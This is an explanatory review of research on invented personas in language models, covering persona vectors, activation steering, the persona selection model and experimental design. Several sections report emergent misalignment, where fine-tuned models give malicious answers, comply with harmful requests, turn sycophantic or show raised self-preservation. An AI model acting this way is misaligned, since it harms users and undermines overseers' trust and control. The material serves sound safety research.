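# Arbitrary invented personas as controlled tests of how language models acquire and express character

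## What is a persona in a language model, and what makes one arbitrary?

A persona is a bundle of traits, values and style that a language model represents and expresses as one character. One example is the assistant persona, the polite helper in a chat product, which developers put a good deal of training into. Researchers want to know how training gives a model a character and how they can change it afterwards. Many study traits that matter in their own right, such as malice or flattery. Others invent an unimportant trait, such as a habit of talking about bees, train a model to have it, and observe what happens. This kind of invented character is an arbitrary persona. Researchers choose its traits or its label because the model has few prior associations with them and because they carry little moral weight.

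### How a chat model gets its character

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast collection of books, articles, code and forum threads. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives. Developers turn it into a chat model through post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect demonstrations (prompts paired with the responses they want) and adjust the model's parameters to make such responses more probable. In preference training, annotators choose between two responses, and developers train the model to produce responses like the chosen ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback does this through a separate reward model that learns to predict the annotators' choices, while direct preference optimisation trains on the choices themselves. According to *Are we aligning the model or just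 its mask*, an annotator who picks one answer over another is also unintentionally choosing which character the model will play.

Full fine-tuning changes all of a model's parameters. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, takes less compute. It keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and learns a small correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so that the model computes with W + BA. Many persona experiments use LoRA, and their results might not carry over to full fine-tuning if the two methods spread behaviour differently. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) compared them on a 14-billion-parameter model trained to give unsafe advice. The relation between unsafe answers on the training topic and unsafe answers on other topics was much the same under both methods.

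For each token a model reads or writes, every layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. Each layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream. Some traits correspond to a direction in this space of numbers. Mukherjee and colleagues computed a direction for unsafe advice by averaging the residual stream over unsafe answers to a set of medical questions, then subtracting the average over safe answers to the same questions. Such a direction is called a persona vector. One way to steer a model, meaning to change how strongly it expresses a trait, is to add a multiple of the trait's persona vector to the activations while the model writes.

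### What counts as a persona

Researchers do not agree on what makes a set of traits a persona. In December 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* loosely defined personas as "collections of correlated propensities". The correlations come from the pretraining text. If sarcastic people in that text also tend to be unhelpful, a model that learns to be sarcastic may also become unhelpful without being trained to.

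*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a persona as the latent characteristics that persist across the documents one speaker produces. A person may write formally at work and casually to friends and still have a single persona, because the way they respond to each situation stays fixed. Their values, however, must stay consistent.

The two definitions treat a single invented trait differently. A model that mentions bees whenever a user forbids it something behaves perfectly regularly once one knows the situation, which meets half of Minder and colleagues' definition, but the habit expresses no values. By the other definition, a lone quirk is hardly a persona, because no other traits correlate with it. An experiment that instils one invented trait therefore tests how a model acquires a trait. To test how it acquires a character, researchers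 have to invent several traits and make them correlate.

Mukherjee and colleagues use a third, purely behavioural definition of a persona, as a consistent pattern of behaviour that a short phrase such as "unsafe" can describe. They measure its expression rate, which is the share of sampled responses that a second language model classifies as showing the pattern. This definition is the easiest to work with, but it doesn't describe what goes on inside the model. Researchers have still not settled on a definition, and *Concrete research ideas on AI personas*, a project list published by the Center on Long-Term Risk in February 2026, includes "clarify definitions around personas" among its open problems.

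### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that post-training selects the assistant from among the characters in pretraining text rather than building it from nothing. They work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and say the idea is older than their essay. To predict a novel, a speech or a forum argument well, a model has to represent the people in it, including what they want and how they talk. Pretraining therefore leaves the model able to simulate many characters. Post-training then shifts probability towards one of them and refines it, and users meet that character as the assistant.

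The formal statement in *The persona selection model* treats each training example as a piece of evidence about who the assistant is. It is in words, but the words describe Bayes' rule. Let h be a hypothesis about the assistant's character, x a prompt and y the response that the model is trained to give. If the prompt alone says nothing about h, then

P(h | x, y) = P(y | x, h) · P(h) / Σ P(y | x, h′) · P(h′)

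Here P(h) is the character's weight before the example, and P(y | x, h) is the probability that the character would give response y. The sum in the denominator runs over all candidate characters h′ and makes the weights add up to one. Characters that were more likely than average to give y gain weight, and the others lose it.

Some made-up numbers show how fast this can work. Suppose the model gives 99% of its weight to a careful assistant, which leaves a security hole in 1% of its code answers, and 1% to a malicious one, which leaves a hole in 50%. After one training example with a security hole, the malicious character has 34% of the weight, and after a second it has 96%. This is how Marks and colleagues explain emergent misalignment, the finding that a model fine-tuned on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, may misbehave broadly and even express a wish to harm people.

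If the training response is a remark about bees, P(y | x, h) is about equal for malicious and careful characters, because neither kind is fonder of bees. The term cancels, and their weights stay about the same. This suggests a more precise definition of "arbitrary" than "silly". A trait is arbitrary with respect to another property, such as malice, to the extent that characters with and without that property are equally likely to show the trait.

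The same example is hard to explain with the model. Hardly anyone in the pretraining text answers a prohibition with facts about bees, so there is no existing character with that trait to select. If fine-tuning instils the trait anyway, either it has added something to an existing character or "selection" must be defined broadly enough to include building one. Selection is harder to distinguish from building with loaded traits, those with strong associations from pretraining or safety training, because the pretraining text already contains many villains and flatterers.

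There is decent evidence that some selection occurs. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) examined models' activations as they portrayed 275 different roles. Marks and colleagues cite its finding that one direction tracks how assistant-like the current character is, with the default assistant at the far end, close to helpful professional types. The same direction exists in the corresponding base models, so post-training did not create it.

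Marks, Lindsey and Olah qualify their account in several ways. They do not claim that knowing the assistant's character would explain everything a chat model does, and they leave open whether a model might have goals that belong to no character. They also do not claim that there is one coherent assistant. Post-training still leaves a distribution over characters, which shifts as the conversation proceeds. They accept that post-training can teach new abilities, and that models sometimes drop out of character or play the character badly.

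Their strongest reservation is about the equation itself. Taken strictly, it would mean that a fine-tuned model is still a pure predictor of text that has merely updated on some evidence, which they call "somewhat too strong". One of their reasons comes from an experiment in which they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message. In it, the user promised to flip a coin and pose a pleasant probability puzzle on heads or ask for help poisoning a city's water on tails. The message broke off just as the coin landed. The model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, while the base model put the odds near even across many variants of the test. The assistant's preferences had evidently affected how the model completed the user's text. They also note that some internal features exist only after post-training, although these seem to be few. Features left over from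 pretraining may be easier for researchers to find, which would bias the interpretability evidence in the theory's favour. In their experience, a large expansion of post-training during 2025 did not make the theory predict worse, but they think it might yet do so.

A further weakness is that nobody can write down P(h) for a real model. If the example above included a third character, a well-meaning programmer who is careless about security, and such programmers were common enough in the pretraining text, the theory would instead predict that training on insecure code makes the assistant sloppy without changing its morals. The theory could have explained either result after the fact. Much of the appeal of arbitrary personas is that the experimenter decides which traits go together, and so can say in advance what the theory predicts.

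### Four kinds of arbitrary persona

*Story Imprinting* (2026) tested invented traits by fine-tuning models on short stories in which helpful characters start talking about bees when told not to do something, while dismissive characters talk about crows. The researchers chose nonsense traits because their base rate, meaning how often a model shows them before any intervention, is close to zero. If the assistant later brings up bees, the stories must have caused it. The researchers add that their results may conflict with the persona selection model, since the stories contain only human characters and no AI.

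Arbitrary styles use behaviour that the model can already produce well. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) took short mathematics questions and rewrote the answers in Spanish and in capital letters, keeping them correct. The style is arbitrary because Spanish and capitals have no reason to occur together and neither has any bearing on the mathematics. Such traits are also easy to score, since a few lines of code can count capital letters without anyone having to judge the style.

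When a persona is an arbitrary role label, its behaviour may be ordinary, but the link between its name and that behaviour is made up. In *Taken out of context* (2023), Berglund and colleagues described seven fictitious chatbots to a model. Pangolin answers in German, Aardvark replies to the name of a country with its international calling code, and Narwhal gives the sentiment of the input. Nothing about a pangolin suggests German, and a GPT-3 base model that had not seen the descriptions performed the right task 2% of the time. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reused the names with GPT-4o, and its Axolotl uses only words beginning with a vowel. Tan and colleagues similarly trained a model to write in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob".

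The most radical approach uses no natural language. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model from scratch on meaningless tokens. The tokens are generated from hidden "steps", each with a small grammar that can render it as several different strings, much as one idea can be phrased in several ways. A domain, the equivalent of a topic, is a set of steps plus a graph of which step may follow which. To make a prompt, the researchers take a random walk through the graph, turn each step into tokens, and put a task label in front. Each task has two versions of a rule for which steps make up the answer. In one task, for example, the answer is the last step of the walk under the first version and the first step under the second. The researchers call the first version aligned and the second misaligned, but state that neither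 is intrinsically correct or safer. A model that has switched to the second version has a persona only in the behavioural sense of a consistent pattern with a short description, but the experimenters know everything in its training data.

These kinds overlap. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) uses an artificial language whose sentences are short biographies with names, jobs and locations. In this language, "aligned" means only that a sentence obeys the applicable rules. This is nearly a token world, except that its vocabulary looks like English.

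Arbitrariness is a matter of degree, and researchers can misjudge it. One of the seven chatbots, Albatross, answers every question incorrectly, which is close to dishonesty. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models to profess odd but harmless tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and the models became misaligned in unrelated conversations. Models that they trained on popular tastes did not. In terms of Bayes' rule, the odd tastes seem to be evidence to the model about a speaker's other traits, even though most people would consider bad taste in music neutral.

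"Synthetic" and "arbitrary" are different properties, though the words often appear together. A synthetic persona is one that researchers made and gave to the model. Minder and colleagues write theirs into the pretraining text, and it follows a constitution of moral values, so it is synthetic but not arbitrary. A trait can also look arbitrary without anyone having designed it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the growing use of goblin metaphors by the company's models to a reward signal for a "Nerdy" personality, which happened to favour answers that mentioned such creatures. In survey research, "synthetic persona" has another meaning. The synthetic personas in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) are demographic profiles, with details such as age, country and education, which researchers give to a model so that it can stand in for a human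 respondent. Those profiles are meant to be realistic, unlike a persona invented to talk about bees.

Researchers hope the bee-talker will give them a controlled experiment, but it may fail to do so in two ways. First, choosing an arbitrary trait may not remove the associations that confound experiments on evil or flattery, but only replace them with others that are harder to see. Second, even if the experiment is free of such associations, its results for bees and capital letters may not apply to traits that the model already had strong associations with, or that it picked up in ordinary training.

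## Why is evidence from traits like evil and sycophancy hard to interpret?

Much of the evidence on how language models represent and acquire character comes from undesirable traits. Researchers developed the persona vector method mainly on evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts), and the best-known case of a model taking on a new character, emergent misalignment, concerns malice. Other groups have reproduced both results, but their causes are much harder to identify because a model's training data already discusses such traits at length and its developers have already trained it to suppress them.

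### How to extract and use a persona vector

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) summarises a method that Chen, Arditi and colleagues published that year. The method starts with a trait's name and a plain-language description. For evil, the description in *Steering at the Source* (2026) begins "actively seeking to harm, manipulate, and cause suffering to humans". An automated pipeline turns the name and description into opposing system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation). Some tell the model to be evil, others tell it to be harmless, and the model answers the same questions under both kinds. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) applied the procedure to 50 behaviours, using five prompts of each kind and 20 questions, for a total of 200 examples per behaviour.

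Models do not always follow such prompts. A second language model, the judge, therefore scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discard answers that score too low. They then average the activations over the remaining answers and subtract, much as Mukherjee and colleagues did for unsafe advice. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, write the persona vector at layer l as

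v_l = h̄_l⁺ − h̄_l⁻

where h̄_l⁺ is the mean activation over answers that show the trait and h̄_l⁻ is the mean over answers that show its opposite.

Each layer yields its own vector, so researchers have to choose a layer. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) reports that the method has no automatic way to choose one, and uses the middle layer. Bas and Novak used layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used layer 16 or 20 because earlier work had found that middle-to-late layers were the most effective.

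In symbols, steering at that layer is

h_l ← h_l + α · v_l

A positive α pushes the model towards the trait and a negative α pushes it away. The right strength differs between models. An α of 2 worked for the Qwen model in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, but two other models produced nonsense at that strength and needed an α of 1. Bas and Novak found that as α increases, expression of the trait first rises and then falls, while coherence falls throughout.

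Researchers can also use the vector for measurement. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) gives the formula s = ⟨a, v⟩, the projection of an answer's average activation a onto the vector v. Comparing s before and after fine-tuning shows how far the model has moved along the trait's direction. Researchers can also predict this shift before training by projecting the training responses and the model's own responses to the same prompts onto the vector, then taking the difference.

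Chen and colleagues tested these methods on two small chat models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Steering with each vector produced the corresponding trait, and the projection rose before the model began an evil answer. After fine-tuning on a range of datasets, the shift along a trait's vector correlated with the change in that trait, with coefficients between 0.76 and 0.97. Among samples from real conversations, training on those with the highest projection difference for sycophancy produced the most sycophantic models.

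The researchers could undo an unwanted shift by subtracting the vector after training, but this somewhat reduced the model's general ability. Adding the vector *during* training worked better. Because the vector already pushes the model toward the trait, training changes the weights less in that direction, and the model stays closer to its old character once the vector is removed. In a preliminary check, the researchers added the evil vector while training on correct medical answers. The model scored 72.3% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 72.4% before training and 68.8% after the same training without the vector.

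### Emergent misalignment and the toxic persona

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security holes. They then asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave practically none. When they changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a class, training on the same code did not have this effect.

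Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, reran the experiment on four models, with secure code as a control. GPT-4o scored the answers for alignment from 0 to 100:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

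The effect is large in all four. In Qwen3, however, harmless code produced about a third of the drop.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025, later at ICLR 2026), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They had a model write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning on wrong answers in any field made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. One model trained on bad car advice suggested "Rob a bank" when asked for quick ways to make money.

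To see what had changed, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many directions, or latents, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained one with 2.1 million latents on the base model's activations on pretraining text. They ranked the latents by how much more active each became after fine-tuning on wrong answers, steered the original model with the top 1,000 one by one, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

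The strongest of the ten latents responds in pretraining text mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters, which is why it is called the "toxic persona" latent. Adding it to GPT-4o's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models made them behave better. Its activity also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. That activity rose when only 5% of the training answers were bad, while the misalignment score stayed at zero until about 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were bad. Training on just 120 examples of secure code brought the insecure-code model back to 0.1% misalignment.

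### Pretraining has already supplied the trait

Wang and colleagues' explanation of their result is similar to the persona selection model's. They think fine-tuning on wrong answers amplified villains that GPT-4o had learned about in pretraining. If they are right, the result depends both on how fine-tuning changes a model and on what people on the internet have written about those who give bad advice, and the experiment cannot separate these two influences.

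Evil also emerges long before anyone fine-tunes the model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied OLMo-3 7B, which has public checkpoints from throughout pretraining. They extracted working persona vectors after only 0.22% of pretraining, and these early vectors could still steer the finished chat model. Evil was among the quickest traits to form, while humour had barely emerged by the end. Training a chat model to adopt an evil persona can therefore show how training strengthens an existing trait, but it reveals little about how a new one forms.

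Bas and Novak's comparison of steering with prompting suggests that this matters for steering too. On misaligned traits such as deception, steering scored 71.3 out of 100 and prompting the same model scored 69.4. On public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored only 51.4, while prompting scored 89.1. They infer that steering can amplify dispositions the model already represents densely, but cannot add knowledge. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and public figures differ from traits in many other ways. If they are right, though, steering should work better for evil than for characters the model represents less densely.

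Researchers disagree about whether associations with a character explain emergent misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how close each of 822 test prompts was to the training data in the original model's activations. Fine-tuned models tended to give more evil answers to prompts that were closer to the training data. The correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset. Models that were simply told to be evil showed no such pattern, which Li and colleagues take as evidence against the idea that fine-tuning switches a model wholesale to an evil persona.

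Format also mattered. Changing the format while keeping the content, for example by rewriting bad medical advice as code, cut misalignment by about half on average. In one Qwen model, the misalignment direction from bad medical advice was nearly parallel to the direction from odd but harmless tastes, with a cosine similarity of 0.80. Writing the same tastes as code lowered the similarity to −0.12.

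Costa and Vicente propose a third explanation, that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to play characters at all. They asked models to answer a moral questionnaire as 100 different people. GPT-4o chose one of the two extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code, and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code.

These explanations can all be partly true. When the trait is malice, they are hard to tell apart because malicious characters, harmful advice and advice-like questions occur together in the model's training text.

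### Safety training acts on the same trait

Developers train chat models not to be evil or sycophantic, so any experiment on these traits also measures how well that training holds up. Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered OLMo-3 after each stage of post-training and found that supervised fine-tuning weakened only the effect of the impolite vector. Preference training, the next stage, removed much of the effect of the evil and sycophantic vectors. A researcher who had tested only the final model might have concluded that these vectors represented their traits poorly.

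Models show a similar resistance in role-play. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) had leading models play 800 fictional characters and scored how faithful they were. The average fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 2.62 for villains, and models did worst with traits such as "deceitful" and "manipulative". *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026) found that alignment training after supervised fine-tuning greatly widened the gap between moral and immoral characters, though villains may also be harder to write.

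This could contaminate the persona vector. To extract a vector for evil, researchers compare answers where the model complied with a prompt it would normally resist to answers where the prompt gave it nothing to resist. The difference may include willingness to comply as well as malice. A prompt that asks for an opinion about bees avoids this problem because the model would not normally resist it.

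In their work on emergent misalignment, Wang and colleagues used as a control a "helpful-only" GPT-4o that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Supervised fine-tuning on wrong answers misaligned it about as much as the ordinary version, so safety training does not seem to cause the effect. But when they used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers, the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one.

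### Loaded traits move together

When Chen and colleagues trained a model on one of their datasets, which consists of maths questions with mistaken answers, it became more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucination. They also found that the shift along one trait's vector correlated with the change in a different trait at between 0.34 and 0.86, a range that overlaps with the one for matching traits.

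Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, raised each of 24 traits in three models, using system prompts, examples in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and scored the models on all the other traits. The average change in the other traits was about a quarter of the change in the target trait. Sycophancy tended to rise and fall with narcissism, power-seeking and claims of superintelligence. Some of these changes would have been hard to guess. For example, training a model to claim that it was sentient raised self-preservation by 1.10 standard deviations (on a log-odds scale), and training it to be cooperative raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84.

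An experimenter who raises sycophancy and sees more power-seeking therefore cannot conclude that the first trait causes the second, because the training examples may have displayed some of both. To prevent this, Hunter and colleagues scored every example for every trait and removed or rewrote the ones that overlapped, but they still say that their data "never cleanly elicits a single trait". Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also produced patterns of spillover between traits that correlated at only 0.42. This is hard to explain if spillover depends purely on which traits go together in people.

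Steering has side effects of this kind too. In *PERSONA* (2026), adding a vector for nervousness also increased the model's carelessness, by 18% as much as it increased nervousness. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vectors for the roles of skeptic, judge and devil's advocate could reduce sycophancy. On average, they achieved 68% of the effect of a purpose-built sycophancy vector in Gemma 2 27B and 98% in Qwen 3 32B. The role vectors were nearly perpendicular to the sycophancy vector, so they were not duplicates of it. In Qwen, even random vectors had some effect. An effect on sycophancy is therefore weak evidence that a vector represents sycophancy.

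### The model may show the trait before the experiment starts

Kelkar and colleagues measured sycophancy by giving the model a user's opinion on a philosophical question and asking it to choose between two answers. Before any steering, Gemma chose the user's answer 59.7% of the time and Qwen 84%. The researchers could not establish whether conformist roles, such as collaborator, make Qwen more sycophantic, partly because its rate was already so high.

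A trait with a substantial base rate can also change for reasons unrelated to the experiment. Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned models on data designed to bring out no particular trait. Even so, Qwen3.5-9B's responses showed less concern for the user, and it complied with more harmful requests. Across their supervised fine-tuning runs, the average shift in each trait correlated at 0.88 with the difference in that trait between the chat model and its base model. Fine-tuning on almost anything seems to undo some post-training, so a rise in a trait like evil or sycophancy may only mean that the assistant persona has weakened.

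Wang and colleagues met a milder version of this problem. Their helpful-only GPT-4o scored 7% for misalignment before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on some harmless human-written datasets raised that score as much as threefold. The researchers could distinguish this increase from emergent misalignment because the extra misaligned answers were mostly of the same few kinds as before.

This confound is serious for sycophancy but much less so for evil. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), OLMo 3 7B gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time before fine-tuning. After training on wrong advice, it gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time, a larger change than drift could plausibly explain.

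### The grader may be scoring badness in general

Most of these figures come from a language model that scores answers. The standard alignment grader described in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) combines human values, helpfulness and safety in one score, so an answer can lose points for being unhelpful as well as for being malicious. Wang and colleagues used a stricter grader that counts malicious intent and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts, but not a wish for more power alone. Misalignment rates from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

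A single score can also hide which kind of misbehaviour a model shows. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona latent made it recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, while steering with a latent for sarcasm and satire caused factual errors.

Graders that score a named trait may show a halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression influences the score for each quality. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) investigates this in language models that mark essays. If the same thing happens with personas, a grader asked about evil may give a high score to an answer that is merely rude or reckless. That could explain why evil, sycophancy and hallucination scores rise together. The persona studies provide little direct evidence either way. Li and colleagues scored 200 answers for evilness by hand and found a correlation of 0.61 with their grader. They consider the grader reliable,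 but its scores account for only about 37% of the variation in the human ones.

The same error could affect a persona vector, because a judge decides which answers are averaged to build it. A vector built from generally nasty answers would correlate well with the scores of a judge that reacts to general nastiness, even if neither measured evil.

In their main test, Kelkar and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two answers directly instead of using graders. In one of their examples, Gemma told a user "I must respectfully disagree" after being steered towards the skeptic role, but chose the same answer as before. A grader who read only the text would probably have recorded a drop in sycophancy.

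### The associations may be what matters

A good objection is that developers worry about emergent misalignment precisely because bad code and malice are connected inside the model, so researchers who remove every such connection may also remove the phenomenon. In *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), OpenAI recommends predicting the effects of training by asking "What sort of person would excel at the task we're training on", and then how that person would behave in other situations. The question has no useful answer if the task gives no information about a person. The toxic persona latent, which can provide a warning when only 5% of the data is bad, would not exist without the villains in pretraining text.

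The reply is convincing if the goal is to learn what a particular flawed dataset will do to a particular model, which requires studying the real trait with its associations intact. It is less convincing as a defence of general claims about how fine-tuning instils a character, because a result that depends on the associations of evil may not hold for a trait with different associations. It also doesn't excuse a biased grader or an uncontrolled base rate, which are measurement faults rather than part of the phenomenon.

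Researchers can fix those faults without inventing any traits. Forced choices, human ratings and scoring every answer for several traits would reveal whether a grader is responding to badness in general. Fine-tuning on secure code or neutral text shows how much of a change any fine-tuning would have caused. Researchers can isolate the effect of safety training by using models that haven't had it, or public checkpoints from each stage of post-training, such as those for OLMo-3. However, few people outside the large companies have access to a leading model without safety training.

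Correlated traits are harder to control for. Researchers can measure the overlap, but the experience of Hunter and colleagues suggests that they cannot filter it out of natural language. No control on a finished model can account for associations from pretraining, because every copy was trained on the same text. Experimenters have to either control the pretraining data or choose a trait that barely appears in it.

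## How is an arbitrary persona designed, and can it be free of prior meaning?

If a model almost never showed a habit before training, an experimenter can attribute the habit to training, but not to any particular part of it. The cause could be the feature of the data being tested, some other feature, or fine-tuning itself. Researchers can separate these causes by training several models on datasets that differ in one respect at a time. Finding a trait or name that means nothing to a model trained on the web is much harder. Psychologists faced a similar difficulty more than a century ago.

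### Choosing a trait, a label and a control

Experimenters should measure the base rate in the model they are going to train, because it varies between models. One experiment in *Story Imprinting* tested how often a model gives harmful advice after a user insults it. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 did so in 0.3% of conversations and Kimi-K2.6 in 2.6%. The researchers read some of Kimi's answers and found it taking back good advice, apparently to placate the user, which is sycophancy rather than sabotage.

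Talk of bees is harder to score than capital letters, because a keyword search would also count a sensible mention of bees in a reply to a gardener. The researchers therefore had a language model rate each reply from 1 to 10 for how well it matched the trait. They counted scores above 5 as matches for bees and crows, and scores of 5 or more for otters and octopuses, the traits in another of their experiments. Experimenters should set the cut-off before they see any results.

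If the trait belongs to a named persona or a type of character, researchers should choose at random which one gets it, preferably after the training text is complete. To compare characters from elite and non-elite universities, *Story Imprinting* generated stories with a placeholder for the university's name and filled it in at the end. If the model writing the stories had been told that a character went to MIT, it might also have made the character rich or set the scene in Boston. This method only works when the characters differ only in a few words. Swapping a few words can't turn a helpful character into a sarcastic one, and *Story Imprinting* acknowledges that such characters may also differ in unintended ways, such as tone.

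A matched control is a model that gets the same training without the trait. Another experiment in *Story Imprinting* shows why one is needed. In each story, one character argues for prioritizing either future generations or people alive today, and an object such as a Yale sweatshirt links that character to a university. After training on stories in which characters linked to elite universities favored future generations, GPT-4.1 chose a future-focused charity 71.8% of the time, up from 16.3% before training. A control model, trained on stories that matched universities to positions at random, chose it 69.2% of the time. Nearly all of the increase therefore came from training on the stories rather than from the link between elite universities and concern for the future. The evidence that universities mattered on this test comes from the reverse pairing, after which the model chose the future-focused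 charity 44.8% of the time, well below the control.

The test prompts should look unlike the training data, or the model may only be repeating a surface pattern. In *Story Imprinting*, each training example was a request for a story followed by the story, while most tests were conversations of several turns in which a second model played the user. The researchers discarded a few replies to the bee and crow triggers that lapsed into story prose. Discarding replies after training can bias a comparison if one group loses more than another, so it helps that the researchers report how many of each 1,000 conversations were left. If the groups were trained by different methods, experimenters also have to match the groups' expression rates before comparing anything else.

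### Swapping labels and traits

Even with a good control, one trait may be easier to learn than another. For example, an experimenter might want to know whether a persona's name affects how well a model learns that persona's trait. In one dataset, the model is taught to write in capitals when told that it is Alice and in Spanish when told that it is Bob. A second dataset swaps the traits, and a third leaves them out.

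| Training data | Answers as Alice | Answers as Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | Capitals | Spanish |
| Version 2 | Spanish | Capitals |
| Control | Ordinary English | Ordinary English |

This is a counterbalanced design. Some made-up results show what the swap adds. In version 1, the model writes in capitals 70% of the time as Alice and in Spanish 40% of the time as Bob, so Alice is 30 points ahead. In version 2, it writes in Spanish 50% of the time as Alice and in capitals 60% of the time as Bob, so Alice is 10 points behind. Let a be the advantage of the name Alice over Bob, and c the advantage of capitals over Spanish. Then

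a + c = 30

a − c = −10

which gives a = 10 and c = 20. An experimenter who ran only version 1 would have credited the name with 30 points, although 20 of them arose because capitals are easier to learn.

The same three datasets allow other comparisons, each of which removes a rival explanation.

| Comparison | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Capitals as Alice: version 1 against control | Any fine-tuning in this format produces capitals |
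| Capitals within version 1: Alice against Bob | The model now writes in capitals under every name |
| Capitals as Alice: version 1 against version 2 | The name Alice brings out capitals whatever the training |
| Alice's lead over Bob, averaged over both versions | Alice is ahead only because she got the easier trait |

*Story Imprinting* used this design for bees and crows, swapping the animals in a second dataset and averaging the results. With more labels, experimenters can draw several pairings at random instead of testing them all, since even seven names and seven traits can be matched one-to-one in 5,040 ways.

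### How many responses and how many training runs

A low base rate makes experiments cheaper. Let p₁ be the expression rate in the control group and p₂ the rate in the trained group. The usual approximation for the number of responses needed in each group is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here z₁ = 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and z₂ = 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, so the first factor is about 7.85. For a rise of five points from a base rate of 0.1%, p₂ is 5.1% and the bracket is 0.0494. Multiplying by 7.85 and dividing by 0.05² gives about 155 responses per group. For a rise from 30% to 35%, the bracket is 0.4375 and n is about 1,370. The lower base rate requires fewer responses because p(1 − p), the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, is close to zero when almost no response shows the trait. With 155 responses per group, the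 smallest rise from 30% that an experimenter could reliably detect is about 15 points.

The approximation is rough when the control group is likely to contain no positive responses. Fisher's exact test does not depend on the approximation, and with 155 responses per group it has about a 77% chance of detecting the rise from 0.1%, so a few more responses per group would be wise.

These numbers only concern the models that the experimenter has already trained. A thousand responses from one model show precisely how often that model talks about bees, but a second model, trained on the same data with a different random seed, may do so more or less often. If σ is the standard deviation of the true rate between training runs, k the number of runs and m the number of responses from each, the variance of a group's average rate is

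σ²/k + p(1 − p)/(k · m)

Sampling more responses per model shrinks only the second term. Suppose σ is five points and the trait has no effect. With one run per group, the difference between the groups would still have a standard deviation of about seven points, even if the experimenter sampled a million responses. To detect a five-point rise with 80% power, an ordinary t-test on the models' rates would need about 17 runs per group. If σ were two points, it would need about four.

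*Story Imprinting* uses two training runs per dataset for bees and crows, and four in most of its other experiments. That is enough to detect differences of tens of points, which are common in its results, but could easily miss a difference of five. Training with new seeds reuses the same stories, so researchers have to generate new ones to find out whether a result depends on those particular stories.

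### The precedent of nonsense syllables

In *Memory* (1885), Hermann Ebbinghaus described an attempt to remove prior meaning from experiments on human learning. He thought poetry and prose were too varied to use, because a striking line or a beautiful metaphor can bring back unrelated memories. Instead, he formed every possible syllable of a vowel sound between two consonants, about 2,300 in all, and drew them at random to make lists. He then memorized the lists himself, reading them aloud to the ticking of a watch.

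Ebbinghaus estimated that only a few dozen of many thousand combinations meant anything. But he warned that the simplicity and homogeneity of his material "must not be overestimated". Some lists were far harder to learn than others, for reasons he could hardly understand. His results varied no more when he memorised parts of Byron's *Don Juan* than when he memorised nonsense lists that took about as long to learn. He suspected his native language had made some combinations of letters easier for him than others.

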